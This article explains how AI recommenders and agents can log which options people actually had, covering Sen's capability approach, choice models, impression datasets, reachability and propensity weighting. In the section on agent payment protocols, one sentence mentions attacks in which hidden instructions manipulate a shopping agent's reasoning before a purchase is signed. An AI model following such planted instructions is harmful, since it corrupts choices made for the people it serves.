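# Recording which options people had: training signals for AI systems meant to serve human freedom

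## Why choices alone do not show what options people had

An option record is data on which options a person had when they made a choice, stored alongside data on what they chose. AI systems that learn from human behaviour often have only the data on what people chose. A recommender system, the software that picks which films, products or posts a user sees, learns from clicks. A robot that learns by watching people has data on their movements. Such systems have to assume which options people had, and the convenient assumption is that people turned down everything they did not do.

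Assuming that people could have chosen the options they didn't choose is particularly harmful in a system meant to serve human freedom. Someone who declined an option and someone who never had it can produce the same data. A system that treats both as refusals will keep withholding the option from the person who wanted it. Designers can partly remedy this by recording which options people had, offering additional options at random, asking people what they wanted but lacked, and penalizing actions that reduce people's options.

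### Fasting and starving

In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen compared a person who fasts with a person who starves involuntarily. Both go without food, and their bodies may be in the same condition. Sen uses the word "functioning" for something a person actually does or is, such as holding a job or being well fed. A person's "capability" is the set of functionings they could really achieve, whether or not they choose them. The two people differ because eating normally is within the faster's capability but not the starving person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities.

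Sen proposed a notation for choices that also applies to data. He writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. If the set shrinks to T and the person still ends up with x, the result is x/T, which is a different outcome even though x is the same. For example, someone who is fasting and then loses access to food still doesn't eat, but is no longer fasting, because "self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice", as Sen put it. A log of behaviour records only x, and an option record adds the set it was chosen from. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) retells the example and adds that AI tools themselves widen or restrict what people can do, so the software that learns from a choice may also have shaped the options the person had.

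### The standard choice model

Much of the research on learning what people want from what they do rests on a single formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it fits many kinds of human feedback to robots, from demonstrations to pressing the off switch. In the notation of Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, slightly simplified, it reads:

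P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every c′ in C

The left side is the probability that a person picks option c. C is the menu of options the person could choose from on that occasion, which economists call the choice set. θ is the person's preferences, which the system is trying to learn, and r(c) is the reward, or value, of option c to someone with those preferences. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive and turns differences in value into ratios of probability. c′ stands for each option on the menu in turn, including the chosen one, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

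That leaves β, the rationality parameter. At zero the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity they always pick the best option on the menu, with every degree of carelessness in between, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. (The simplification concerns feedback such as a spoken instruction, which the full model first translates into robot behaviour before giving it a value. When the options are themselves the things people value, that step drops out.)

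The model is called Boltzmann rationality and is still in use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, applies it to an agent whose own estimates of what is rewarding improve with time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. But the difficulty with menus would remain even if the formula described people perfectly, because C is to the right of the bar, which means the system must already know C before it can learn anything about θ.

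An AI system sometimes knows which options a person had. When a researcher shows someone two robot movements and asks which is better, the options are those two movements. When a person demonstrates a movement instead, the options are all the movements they could have demonstrated, and nobody records those. Jeon and colleagues call such implicit sets of options risky because no one observes them, so the system may have them wrong.

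### A forced choice, worked through

Suppose a system considers two hypotheses about a person. One is that she prefers A by 2, meaning that r(A) exceeds r(B) by 2, and the other is that she prefers B by 2. The system initially gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1.

She chooses A from the menu {A, B}. If she prefers A, the probability of that choice is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.881. If she prefers B, it is 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.119. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of her choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the two results to add up to one. The probability that she prefers A rises from 0.5 to 0.881.

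Now suppose A was the only thing on the menu. The sum in the formula has one term, identical to the numerator, so the probability of choosing A is 1 whichever hypothesis is true. The system's belief correctly stays at 0.5, because her choice gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

If A was the only option but the system wrongly assumes B was also available, each forced choice of A multiplies the system's odds that the person prefers A by e², or about 7.4.

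| Times she took A | Belief that she prefers A, true menu {A} recorded | Belief that she prefers A, menu {A, B} wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9975 |

After three occasions on which she had no choice, the system is nearly certain that she prefers A, and more forced choices would make it surer. If she actually prefers B and later gets a real choice, she will have to pick B three times to bring the system back to even odds. A higher β makes this worse because the system then assumes that people choose more carefully and gives each choice more weight. At β = 2, one forced choice counts as much as two do at β = 1.

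Accounting for uncertainty about the menu slows the growth of the error but does not change its direction. Suppose the system gives even odds, each time, to {A} and {A, B}. After one forced choice of A, its belief that the person prefers A is 0.627, and after three it is 0.826.

Nothing in her behaviour will expose the mistake, either. Freedman and colleagues point out that a wrong menu is easy to detect when the person picks something the system thought impossible, but A was on the assumed menu all along. (Other wrong menus do other kinds of damage, and some do none on average.)

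Economists have known about this problem for decades. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes two reasons why data may lack the menu a person chose from. Sometimes the menu is a fact that nobody recorded, such as which colleges admitted a student. In other cases it depends on what the person had in mind, such as which computers a shopper knew about. The paper's method assumes only that every menu held at least some minimum number of options, so choices can reveal little about preferences. With five possible options and menus of at least two, seeing someone choose A shows only that A is not their least favourite. If menus may hold a single option, and nothing limits how often they do, choices cannot rule out any preferences.

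They applied the method to households' choices of deductible for car collision insurance, which is the part of a claim that the household pays itself. More than three in four households made choices that fit the model only if they had picked from less than the full range of deductibles. That figure depends on the model, which assumes that households follow expected utility theory, the textbook account of choice under risk. Even so, it is strong evidence against the usual simplifying assumption that everyone chose from everything on sale.

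### Five layers of availability

An option can be missing in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. The discussion so far has not distinguished between them. Consider a woman who has not enrolled in an evening course, and an app that recommends courses.

1. The option exists. There may be no such course in her town.
2. The system could offer it. The course may run every week without appearing in the app's database.
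3. The system showed it. The course may sit in the database while the app ranks it too low to reach her screen.
4. The person noticed it. It may have appeared on the screen below the point where she stopped reading.
5. The person could afford and use it. She may have read the description with interest and been unable to pay the fee, or to get home afterwards.

Her not enrolling is good evidence of whether she wanted the course only if all five layers hold. The fifth layer does not depend on the others, since she can be unable to pay the fee for a course she has never heard of.

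*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) assumes that a user clicks on an item exactly when they have been exposed to it and it is relevant to them. The system observes clicks but not exposure or relevance, so a missing click may mean that the user was not exposed to the item, that it was not relevant to them, or both.

One response is to estimate which items users were exposed to. The model in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) alternates between estimating what users like and estimating what they have come across. It gives less weight to a missing click on an item it predicts the user would like, on the assumption that the user probably never saw it. This is sensible, but the correction depends on the model's existing estimate of the user's tastes. If someone has never had the chance to click on a certain kind of item, the model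 has little basis for predicting that they would like it, so their missing clicks are likely to count as refusals.

University libraries provide an unusually clean case, because there the first two layers are beyond doubt. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026), in *Retrievable but Unencountered*, review research on ebook collections, including a Turkish university library that opened 35,624 ebooks to its users before deciding which to buy. Of these, 33,162 had no recorded use. Every title existed and every title was accessible, yet the figures do not tell a librarian whether readers rejected 33,162 books or never came across them. The review lists four things a recorded zero can mean:

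- the system never displayed the title to anyone;
- it displayed the title and nobody noticed;
- somebody noticed the title and passed it over;
- somebody used the book through a channel that the counter missed.

Only the third is about what readers want. The fourth is a measurement fault and corresponds to no layer of availability. The list also omits the fifth layer. That is acceptable for ebooks that are free to the reader, but a builder who applied the list to evening courses would count a woman who could not pay the fee for a course as having chosen not to take it.

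People can fail to notice many of the options they are shown. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed recordings of where 87 people looked while choosing a film from pages laid out like a streaming service, with ten rows of fifteen films. Across 2,375 screens, participants looked at the top-left film 91% of the time and at the first film in the sixth row 57% of the time. A log of what each page contained would list both films every time, whether or not the participant looked at them.

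Even after participants noticed a film, its position affected whether they clicked it. When they looked at the second film in the top row, they clicked it 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the second film in the sixth row, although the rows were in random order. These results show that a record of what was displayed is a poor substitute for a record of what people considered, but they come from one interface and one browsing task, so builders should not reuse the numbers as correction factors.

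The fifth layer returns to Sen. Writers on capability use the term "conversion factors" for the bodily condition, skills, social rules and physical surroundings that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a voter who has every legal right to vote but no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses the example of a bicycle, which gives no transport to a person without legs, even one who finds it delightful. A display log would record neither obstacle.

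### Which signal covers which layer

Each of the four remedies covers some of these layers but not others. Logging menus means storing, with every choice, the items the system displayed and, if the designers keep them, the candidates it considered but did not display. Random insertion replaces an item the system would have shown with one drawn at random, which reveals how people respond to items it would not normally show them. Asking people what they wanted but lacked can uncover a constrained lack, which means going without something because of an obstacle, such as too little money or ill health, rather than by choice. A penalty on shrinking options lowers a system's score when its actions leave people with fewer options within reach than they would otherwise have had.

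| Signal | Exists | System could offer | System showed | Person noticed | Person could afford and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged menus | no | if the log keeps candidates | yes | no | no |
| Random insertion | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Asking people | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Penalty on shrinking options | as modelled | as modelled | no | no | only if the model includes the person's means |

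The entries for asking people hold only if people can name what they lack, which they can't do if they have never heard of it or if their wants have shrunk to fit their circumstances. "As modelled" is also a serious qualification, because the penalty is calculated from the system's own model of the world and misses whatever that model leaves out. The noticing column is the emptiest. Random insertion can put an item on the screen, but a person who ignores it may have rejected it or overlooked it, and people can't report in a survey a display they never noticed.

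None of the works named above describes a deployed system that trains on all four signals, and whether one exists is an open question. Some fields lack even the first signal. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias report that no standard library metric records impressions, which are items displayed to a user whether or not the user acted on them.

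## Logging the menus people were offered

In the forced-choice example, the system went wrong because it had to guess the menu. The direct remedy is to record the menu when the person chooses. Software that offers options on a screen already holds most of this information briefly, so designers mainly have to decide what to keep.

### What to store at each choice

The record below is an invented example from the app that recommends evening courses, on an evening when it had five courses to choose from and room for three.

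| Field | Value in this record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Person | pseudonym 7f3a | Following one person's choices over time |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 19:42 | Telling what she saw before a choice from what she saw after it |
| Place in the app, model version | home screen, ranker 5.1 | Comparing routes to an option; rerunning the ranker |
| Candidates considered | bookkeeping, Spanish, pottery, welding, first aid | Telling courses the app held back from courses it didn't have |
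| Held back, with reason | welding (ranked fourth); first aid (filter on late classes) | Finding rules that remove options |
| Shown, in order | bookkeeping, Spanish, pottery | Listing what she could have picked; correcting for position |
| Propensity | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70; welding 0.45; first aid 0 | Weighting choices in training |
| Reached the visible screen | bookkeeping, Spanish | Removing items she never scrolled to |
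| Chosen | nothing | Learning preferences |
| How the visit ended | closed the app after 41 seconds | Counting menus on which nothing appealed |

A click log would contain nothing about this visit. A designer with the record can see that the woman had two foregone alternatives, meaning options on the menu that she did not take. She never scrolled down to pottery, and welding and first aid never appeared. A system that assumed a menu of all five courses would count five refusals, when she refused at most two.

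Propensity is the probability with which a system showed a given option to a given person. This app picks its three courses partly at random, so welding had a 0.45 chance of appearing and happened not to. (The values add up to three because the app fills three places.) The app has to store these numbers when it picks the courses, since they depend on that evening's candidates and that version of the ranker. Without them, a course's popularity is hard to separate from how often the app shows it. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains that whether a recommender shows an item, where and to whom all depend on its earlier estimate of the item's appeal, so a click rate mixes appeal with exposure. First aid has a propensity of zero, and as long as the filter stays in place, logging can't reveal whether she would have wanted that course.

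Designers easily forget the last field, because nothing happens when a person leaves without choosing. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking dataset, is an exception, since participants could exit a page of films without picking one. When they could pick any film, about 7% of screens ended without a selection (175 of 2,607). When they had to pick from their favourite genre, 12% did (52 of 435). A few of these may be clicks that the software missed, and the two tasks had different instructions, but the difference is consistent with people leaving more often when less of the menu is open to them.

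### Impression datasets, old and new

If a log omits the options people were offered, they are hard to recover later. In 2006 AOL released a log of web searches with the page each user clicked but not the results they passed over. *A Large-Scale Web Search Dataset for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) reconstructed those result lists nearly two decades later, because a ranking system can't be trained on clicks without the results users didn't choose.

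Companies kept impressions but rarely let outsiders use them. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2020), in *ContentWise Impressions*, knew of no open dataset that included them and released one. It covers 42,153 accounts at a film and television service over about four months, with 10,457,810 interactions such as viewings and purchases. It also includes the recommendation lists, divided into 307,453 from which the user picked something and 23,342,617 from which the user picked nothing. Keeping only the lists that led to an interaction would have discarded nearly 99% of the menus.

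The dataset still falls short of an option record. For lists that drew no interaction, it gives the account number, the position on the screen and the titles in order, but not the time, so nobody can tell whether a user passed over a series before or after watching it. It omits rows of titles that the streaming service added itself. The researchers also removed every user who had never watched anything, which is sensible for predicting viewing but excludes the people most likely to have found nothing they wanted on the menu.

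Four years later, *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research that uses such data. The searches returned 1,351 papers, of which 43 met the review's criteria. The review distinguishes "contextual" data, which link each choice to the list it came from, from "global" data, which contain choices and lists but not the links between them. Only contextual data give what Sen wrote as x/S, the choice together with its set. The review also found that even when the menu is logged, there is no agreement on what it means when a user passes over an item. Researchers may treat it as a sign of dislike, as no sign at all, or even as a sign that the user liked the item without acting on it.

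ContentWise's records start with what appeared on screen, so they don't show what the system considered and dropped. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes those earlier stages, using logs from the short-video app Kuaishou. For each request, Kuaishou's system retrieved 8,000 videos and then cut them in stages to 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and finally 6. The dataset contains samples of what each stage removed, for about 42,000 users over 37 days. Of its 82 million different videos, 89% were never shown to any of those users. The system could have offered these videos but didn't, so not watching them is no evidence of a user's taste.

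RecFlow also records whether each video appeared on the user's screen. Only one video fits at a time, and people close the app before they reach the sixth. Users saw about four videos per request on average, so a log of what the system sent would have overstated the menu by almost half. The published fields include each video's rank at the later stages but not its propensity.

Newer datasets still record menus. *When History Misleads* (2026) describes two of them, Qilin (2025), which has searches and sessions from a Chinese app, and KuaiSearch (2026), which has shopping searches on Kuaishou. Both list the items shown for each request and record the clicks. But the researchers used only requests that had led to a click. That suited their task of predicting the clicked item and discarded every search on which the user found nothing. *SOLAR* (2026), a recommendation model, was trained on Microsoft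 News data that included menus, but its training went beyond them. Its developers took the articles each user had been offered and added others from the whole news pool as negative examples, meaning things the user supposedly did not want. Some of the added articles were random, some popular and some similar to the displayed articles.

Commercial platforms can keep more careful logs. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a platform where people search for apps. The platform stores one row per result, recording the search, the result's position, the user's experimental group and whether the user installed the app. It adds rows for results on later pages only if the user scrolls that far.

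A log can also be accurate but cover only a small part of what people saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of data from a mobile news app. For 11,440 clicks, the app had logged a recommendation list for the same user and day, but only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on it. Lists of the same length drawn from that day's recommended articles would have matched 9.13%. Readers mostly found news elsewhere in the app, and headline sections alone accounted for 65.4% of clicks. The log also lacked the order of events within a day, so a match did not prove that the reader had seen the recommendation before clicking. Treating those lists as the readers' menus would have been wrong for most of the clicks. The sample record therefore includes the place in the app and a time precise to the minute.

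### Item reachability: what a person could have brought up

A menu log records only what a system offered a person given how they behaved. Suppose a recommender never shows a certain documentary to either of two people. The first would have seen it after rating two similar films highly, but the second would not have seen it whatever ratings they gave. Their logs look alike, but the second person has fewer options. They differ in item reachability, which is whether, or how probably, a user could get a recommender to show an item by changing their own inputs.

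Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, define it through an optimization problem for a user u and an item i:

minimize cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u), subject to i ∈ π(r)

Here r_u is the user's current ratings, and M(r_u) is all the ways the app lets them change those ratings, such as editing old ones or rating the next five films. π(r) is the set of items the system would recommend given ratings r, and the cost term measures how far the user has to depart from their current or predicted ratings. An item is reachable if at least one permitted r puts it among the recommendations. A user's "recourse" is the share of unseen items they can reach, and the system's "availability" is the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

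An item can be in the catalogue yet out of everyone's reach. Many recommenders describe each film and each user by a short list of numbers, then predict a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Take three films with the numbers (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). A user at (3, 1) gives them scores of 12, 4 and 8, and a user at (1, 3) gives them 4, 12 and 8. The third film lies midway between the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs and can never exceed both. If the app recommends one film at a time, no one will see the third film until they have seen one of the others, whatever ratings they give. Dean and colleagues prove that in such systems, if you plot all the items as points and stretch a skin around them, the available items are the ones at the corners.

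They tested models trained on ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. With 16 numbers per film, only about 60% of films passed their test of availability for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% did. Every film that passes the test is available, but some that fail may be available too. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and being unavailable could keep them from getting more, since people don't rate films they never see.

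However, larger models can be harder for users to steer. A user has full control only if they can change at least as many ratings as the model has numbers per film, so a newcomer with ten ratings has very little control over a large model. When users could only react to five new films, they could reach slightly more of the catalogue if the system picked those films at random than if it picked the ones it expected them to like best.

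This version of reachability is all or nothing, and many recommenders choose partly at random. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore replace the yes or no with a probability:

ρ*(u, i) = max P(the system shows i to u after action a), where the maximum runs over every action a open to the user

Suppose a system has 1,001 unseen items, recommends the top one 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. An item's ρ* is 0.9 if the user can push it to the top, and 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.0001, if not. Randomness gives every item some chance, but the user can't direct it. Curmei and colleagues also divide ρ* by the item's probability when the user does nothing special. This ratio, which they call "lift", separates the user's influence from the chance the system would give the item anyway.

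The audit compared two common kinds of model on a smaller MovieLens dataset. Both tended to recommend films with high average ratings. In a model that scores films by their similarity to others the user has rated, this tendency barely weakened when users did everything they could to bring up other films (the rank correlation went from 0.95 to 0.94). In a multiply-and-add model, it fell from 0.87 to 0.57. Menu logs from either system would have shown the same bias towards well-rated films, but not that only the second model's users could do much to change it.

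Curmei and colleagues also proved that reachability need not reduce accuracy. In a multiply-and-add model, a designer can give every film one extra number, chosen so that all films are the same distance from the centre and therefore all lie at corners. Each user also gets an extra number, set to zero, so current predictions don't change. The proof assumes that users have enough films to rate and can give ratings of any size, but a five-star scale limits the size of ratings.

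Both measures cover only the next round of recommending and rating. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend them to several rounds in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, and give a method that works without access to the system's internals. In their experiments, users could steer their recommendations better with a standard multiply-and-add model than with a recurrent neural network, but other users' ratings also changed those recommendations more.

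Reachability should be calculated periodically and stored with the option record, which is one reason to store the model version. It is an upper bound, because it assumes a person who knows which ratings to change and makes the effort to change them. A high value therefore doesn't show that anyone was offered the item. A low value is more useful, because it shows that not watching something can't be counted as declining it.

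### When an assistant or agent hides the menu

All of these methods assume that the person sees several options. Someone who asks an assistant for a hotel and gets one suggestion has a menu of two options, that hotel or none. If an agent books the hotel without checking with her first, she has no menu of hotels, and her only choice was what to ask for. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes how the stages of shopping, from considering products to evaluating them, increasingly take place inside a language model between the buyer and the seller.

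What a person's choice shows about her preferences depends on which options she had. Suppose an agent compares 40 hotels and suggests one to a woman, who accepts. In the standard choice model, her acceptance is evidence that she prefers this hotel to no booking. If the log lists all 40 hotels as her menu, a system trained on it will infer that she prefers this one to 39 others she was never shown. The agent did choose among the 40, but it used its own estimate of her preferences. Training on that choice as if it were hers would treat the agent's estimate as evidence that the estimate is correct.

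An option record for an agent therefore needs two menus, the agent's and the person's. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), a simulation of shopping platforms that compete for the attention of a user's agent, keeps them apart. The simulated user sees the agent's shortlist but not the full evidence about each item, and may take anything on the list or buy nothing. For a real agent, a builder would have to store:

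- the request in the person's own words, and separately any conditions the agent inferred;
- the searches it ran and what came back, with prices and availability at that time;
- the candidates it dropped, with the reason for each;
- what the person saw before approving, and whether they could ask for alternatives;
- what they approved, changed, declined or later cancelled.

The log needs to include the search results alongside the reasons for a selection. Those reasons are the language model's own account, and a reviewer can check "too expensive" only against the prices the agent found.

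Some agents already keep part of this information while they work. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark of shopping conversations, instructs its shopping assistant to track rejected products and the reasons for rejecting them, unresolved uncertainties, and candidates that no longer fit what the user has said. Saving that working memory at the end of a session would give a builder much of the list above, provided it separated the products the user rejected from those the agent ruled out itself.

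Payment records cover a later stage. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases that agents make on people's behalf. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, provides for signed "mandates" and receipts, one pair for what the agent buys and another for the payment, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. It does not cover catalogues. According to AP2's *Core concepts*, the shopping agent works out what the user needs, builds the cart and then obtains authorization. The signed evidence therefore covers the cart the agent filled but not the alternatives it passed over.

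*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a signed cart is strong evidence of what somebody signed, but not that the cart matched the person's request. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) finds that neither AP2 nor the rival protocol from OpenAI and Stripe specifies what evidence a person needs in order to approve an agent's action. It also cites attacks in which hidden instructions manipulate the agent's reasoning before anyone signs, so every signature is valid even though the choice was corrupted.

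Later changes to an offer can also make it unclear what someone accepted. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records that agents and businesses could share, describes a purchasing agent whose supplier offers a substitute part. A valid mandate alone does not establish which version of the offer a later acceptance refers to. The study also describes an existing system, CHAP, that records the decisions of people and agents in a shared workspace as signed entries in a log that can be added to but not changed. Such a log could hold menus as well as decisions, if the agents recorded them.

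Regulation may give companies a reason to keep such records. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) summarizes guidance that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published on 9 March 2026. Under that guidance, consumer protection law applies to what a company's AI agents do just as it does to what its people do. A customer who suspects that an agent steered her to an expensive hotel would need to know which cheaper ones it had found, and a payment receipt doesn't list them.

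### What a log misses and what it costs

Even a complete log covers only the options in the system's own catalogue and misses obstacles outside the interface. The woman who closed the course app after 41 seconds would have left the same record whether she found the courses dull or could not afford them.

It is also hard to log which options people noticed. Designers often try to infer this from clicks, using models that estimate how likely people are to look at each position on a page. De Leon-Martinez and three co-authors fitted several such models to the RecGaze data in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) and found that this approach works poorly on pages with many rows. The model that used recorded eye movements predicted clicks best and came closest to how people browsed. Models fitted only to clicks could predict clicks well and still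 be wrong about where people looked.

Most apps have no eye tracker, but a click is some evidence of what a person noticed. In the film-browsing study, Kang and colleagues found that people who clicked on a film had almost always looked at the films in the rows above it that were visible without swiping. A designer with a similar page could mark those films as probably noticed. This method doesn't work for someone who left without clicking. For that person, the time each item spent on the screen may be the best evidence.

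Storage limits what companies keep. In the mobile advertising data behind *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), 30 days produced 1.59 billion impressions and 14.4 million clicks, or about 111 impressions for every click. Recording the candidates as well multiplies the volume again. If the RecFlow dataset had included all 8,000 videos that the system retrieved for each of its 9.4 million requests, it would have had 75 billion entries, compared with the 38 million videos that people saw.

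They sampled instead. Of the roughly 5,000 videos that the first cut removed from each request, they kept 10 in the first period and 40 in the second. For the last three stages of the second period they kept everything, reasoning that those videos were few and closer to the user's tastes. This is reasonable for improving a recommender, but it biases an option record, because the early cuts remove what the system predicts a person would never want, and the record should expose mistakes in those predictions. A builder with limited storage might do better to sample more heavily from the early cuts for a small random group of users. At Pinterest, which handles nearly a billion searches a day, developers keep the items each search displayed and train on a sample of the searches (*InteractRank*, 2025). Whichever method a builder uses, the record has to include the sampling rate, or nobody can later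 work out how common anything was.

Menus also reveal a good deal about people. A recommender chooses what to show based on its estimate of the person, so a stored menu reflects that estimate. A list of courses on managing debt suggests that the app has classified its user as having money trouble, even if she never opens one. An agent's record reveals even more because it contains her request in her own words and the reasons for each rejection.

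Researchers usually protect users by disguising their identities. The ContentWise researchers replaced every identifier with a random number and shifted all the dates. Li and colleagues took data only from users who had made their personal information public, then scrambled each identifier in two steps, which they argue makes it nearly impossible to identify anyone. But each user keeps the same scrambled identifier throughout, so 37 days of one person's menus remain linked, and somebody who knew a few of the videos that person saw might be able to pick out the rest. The RecGaze researchers were more cautious. They published summaries of where people looked but share the raw eye and cursor movements, which could help someone match participants across datasets, only on request.

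## Learning from logged menus, and what a wrong menu does

A learner can use a menu log to compare each choice only with the other options the person had at the time, and to give extra weight to what people did with options the system rarely showed. Neither method provides information about options that never appeared, and a learner that guesses about them can reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

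### Scoring each choice against its own menu

The standard choice model gives the probability of one choice from one menu. For a series of n choices, the learner multiplies the probabilities:

P(all her choices | θ) = P(c₁ | θ, C₁) × P(c₂ | θ, C₂) × … × P(cₙ | θ, Cₙ)

Each C comes from the log, so the set of alternatives changes from one occasion to the next. For the woman who closed the course app, the menu was bookkeeping, Spanish and leaving. Her visit is evidence that she preferred leaving to either course. Pottery, welding and first aid don't enter the calculation, so the learner's estimates for them change only if it treats tastes for different courses as correlated.

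An experiment with known menus shows how much a wrong menu can distort estimates of what people value. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten bookstore goods at random prices. They fitted the standard choice model to the 7,450 choices twice, once with the real menus and once as if all ten goods had always been on offer. With the real menus, a good's estimated value fell by 0.173 for each extra dollar. Without them, it fell by only 0.054, because expensive goods had appeared more often and so students had bought more of them. The five goods that appeared least often also wrongly appeared to be strongly disliked. One of them scored −1.411 relative to the tenth good, compared with +0.368 when the real menus were used.

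### Weighting by propensity

A log also contains far more observations of the options a system favours than of others. Propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each observation by the option's propensity. Suppose the course app has 1,000 users and picks at random who sees each course, and we want to estimate how many would enrol in a given course if everyone saw it.

| Course | Propensity | Users who saw it | Enrolled | Weight | Estimate if all 1,000 saw it |
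|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.95 | 950 | 95 | 1.05 | 100 |
| Welding | 0.10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| First aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Raw enrolments make bookkeeping look nearly five times as popular as welding, but the weighted figures show that welding is twice as popular. If the app showed welding more often to some users than to others, the weights would have to use each user's own propensity. First aid has no observations to weight, so its zero is an empty sum and not an estimate.

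Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method from medical statistics to recommender systems. To measure how well a system predicts ratings, they use

estimated error = (1 / (U · I)) Σ δ(u, i) / P(u, i)

U is the number of users and I the number of items. The sum runs over the ratings users gave, δ is the error on one rating, and P is the probability of observing that rating. The test used film ratings whose true values were all known, but revealed only 5% of them, mostly favourable ones, as happens when people rate what they like. One set of predictions mistook many one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The second set is better, with a true average error of 0.026 against 0.102 for the first. An unweighted average over the revealed ratings reversed their order,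 giving the second set an error of 0.173 and the first 0.011. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

That accuracy depends on knowing the propensities. A system that controls what it shows can log them, but when users choose what to watch and rate, someone has to estimate the propensities. Weighting also corrects only for what the system showed, so a user who scrolled past welding, or couldn't pay for it, still counts as having turned it down.

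The method's main drawback is noise, since one person's click on an option with a propensity of 0.001 is weighted a thousandfold. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated the evaluation of a recommender that shows each user the ten best of a platform's 10,000 items. When the platform collected data by showing users the ten items that seemed best on rough estimates, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an answer as 100,000 with items drawn evenly from the whole catalogue. A company has good reason to prefer the smaller log, but that log would contain nothing about how a given user responds to the other 9,990 items. Douglas and colleagues also prove that drawing evenly is the safest policy for a designer who knows neither what people like nor which recommender the data will have to evaluate, and someone looking for wants that a system has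 missed is much closer to that position than the company is.

### Options the system never showed

Weighting requires every propensity to be above zero, and real systems often break this rule. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the resulting error when a designer uses an old system's log to estimate how well a new one would do:

bias = −E[ Σ π(y | x) δ(x, y) ], summing over every option y that the old system never showed to person x

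Here π is the probability that the new system would show the option and δ is the average reward it would bring. The estimate therefore leaves out everything people would have gained from options that the old system withheld. If the new system gave 20% of its places to the first aid course, and 30% of the people who saw it would enrol, the estimate would be too low by 0.06 enrolments per place. Collecting more data from the old system would not reduce the error.

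In effect, the method gives every withheld option a reward of zero. When reward means enrolments or clicks, zero is the lowest possible score, so the learner treats an option nobody saw as if everybody had refused it. If the designer instead scores complaints as −1 and silence as 0, zero is the highest possible score, and the learner will favour options it has no data on. In their experiments, changing the reward range from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, with everything else the same, made the plain weighting method perform much worse.

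A builder can check for the problem before training. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the average of π(y | x) divided by the logged propensity and the share of the new system's choices that fall on never-shown options add up to one. If the average is 0.7, about 30% of the new system's choices would be options on which the log has no data.

They compared several remedies on data adapted from image classification and credit-card fraud. Forbidding the new system to pick options that had never been shown worked poorly. Assuming the lowest possible reward for them did somewhat better. Predicting the missing rewards worked well when the prediction model was good and much worse when it was not. Limiting how often the new system may pick an option without data did well throughout, and they recommend it. This is sound advice for avoiding bad recommendations, but it is less helpful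 for a system meant to serve freedom, because an option the old system withheld stays mostly withheld. Predicting rewards can bring such an option back, but the system then has to guess the person's response from options she did have.

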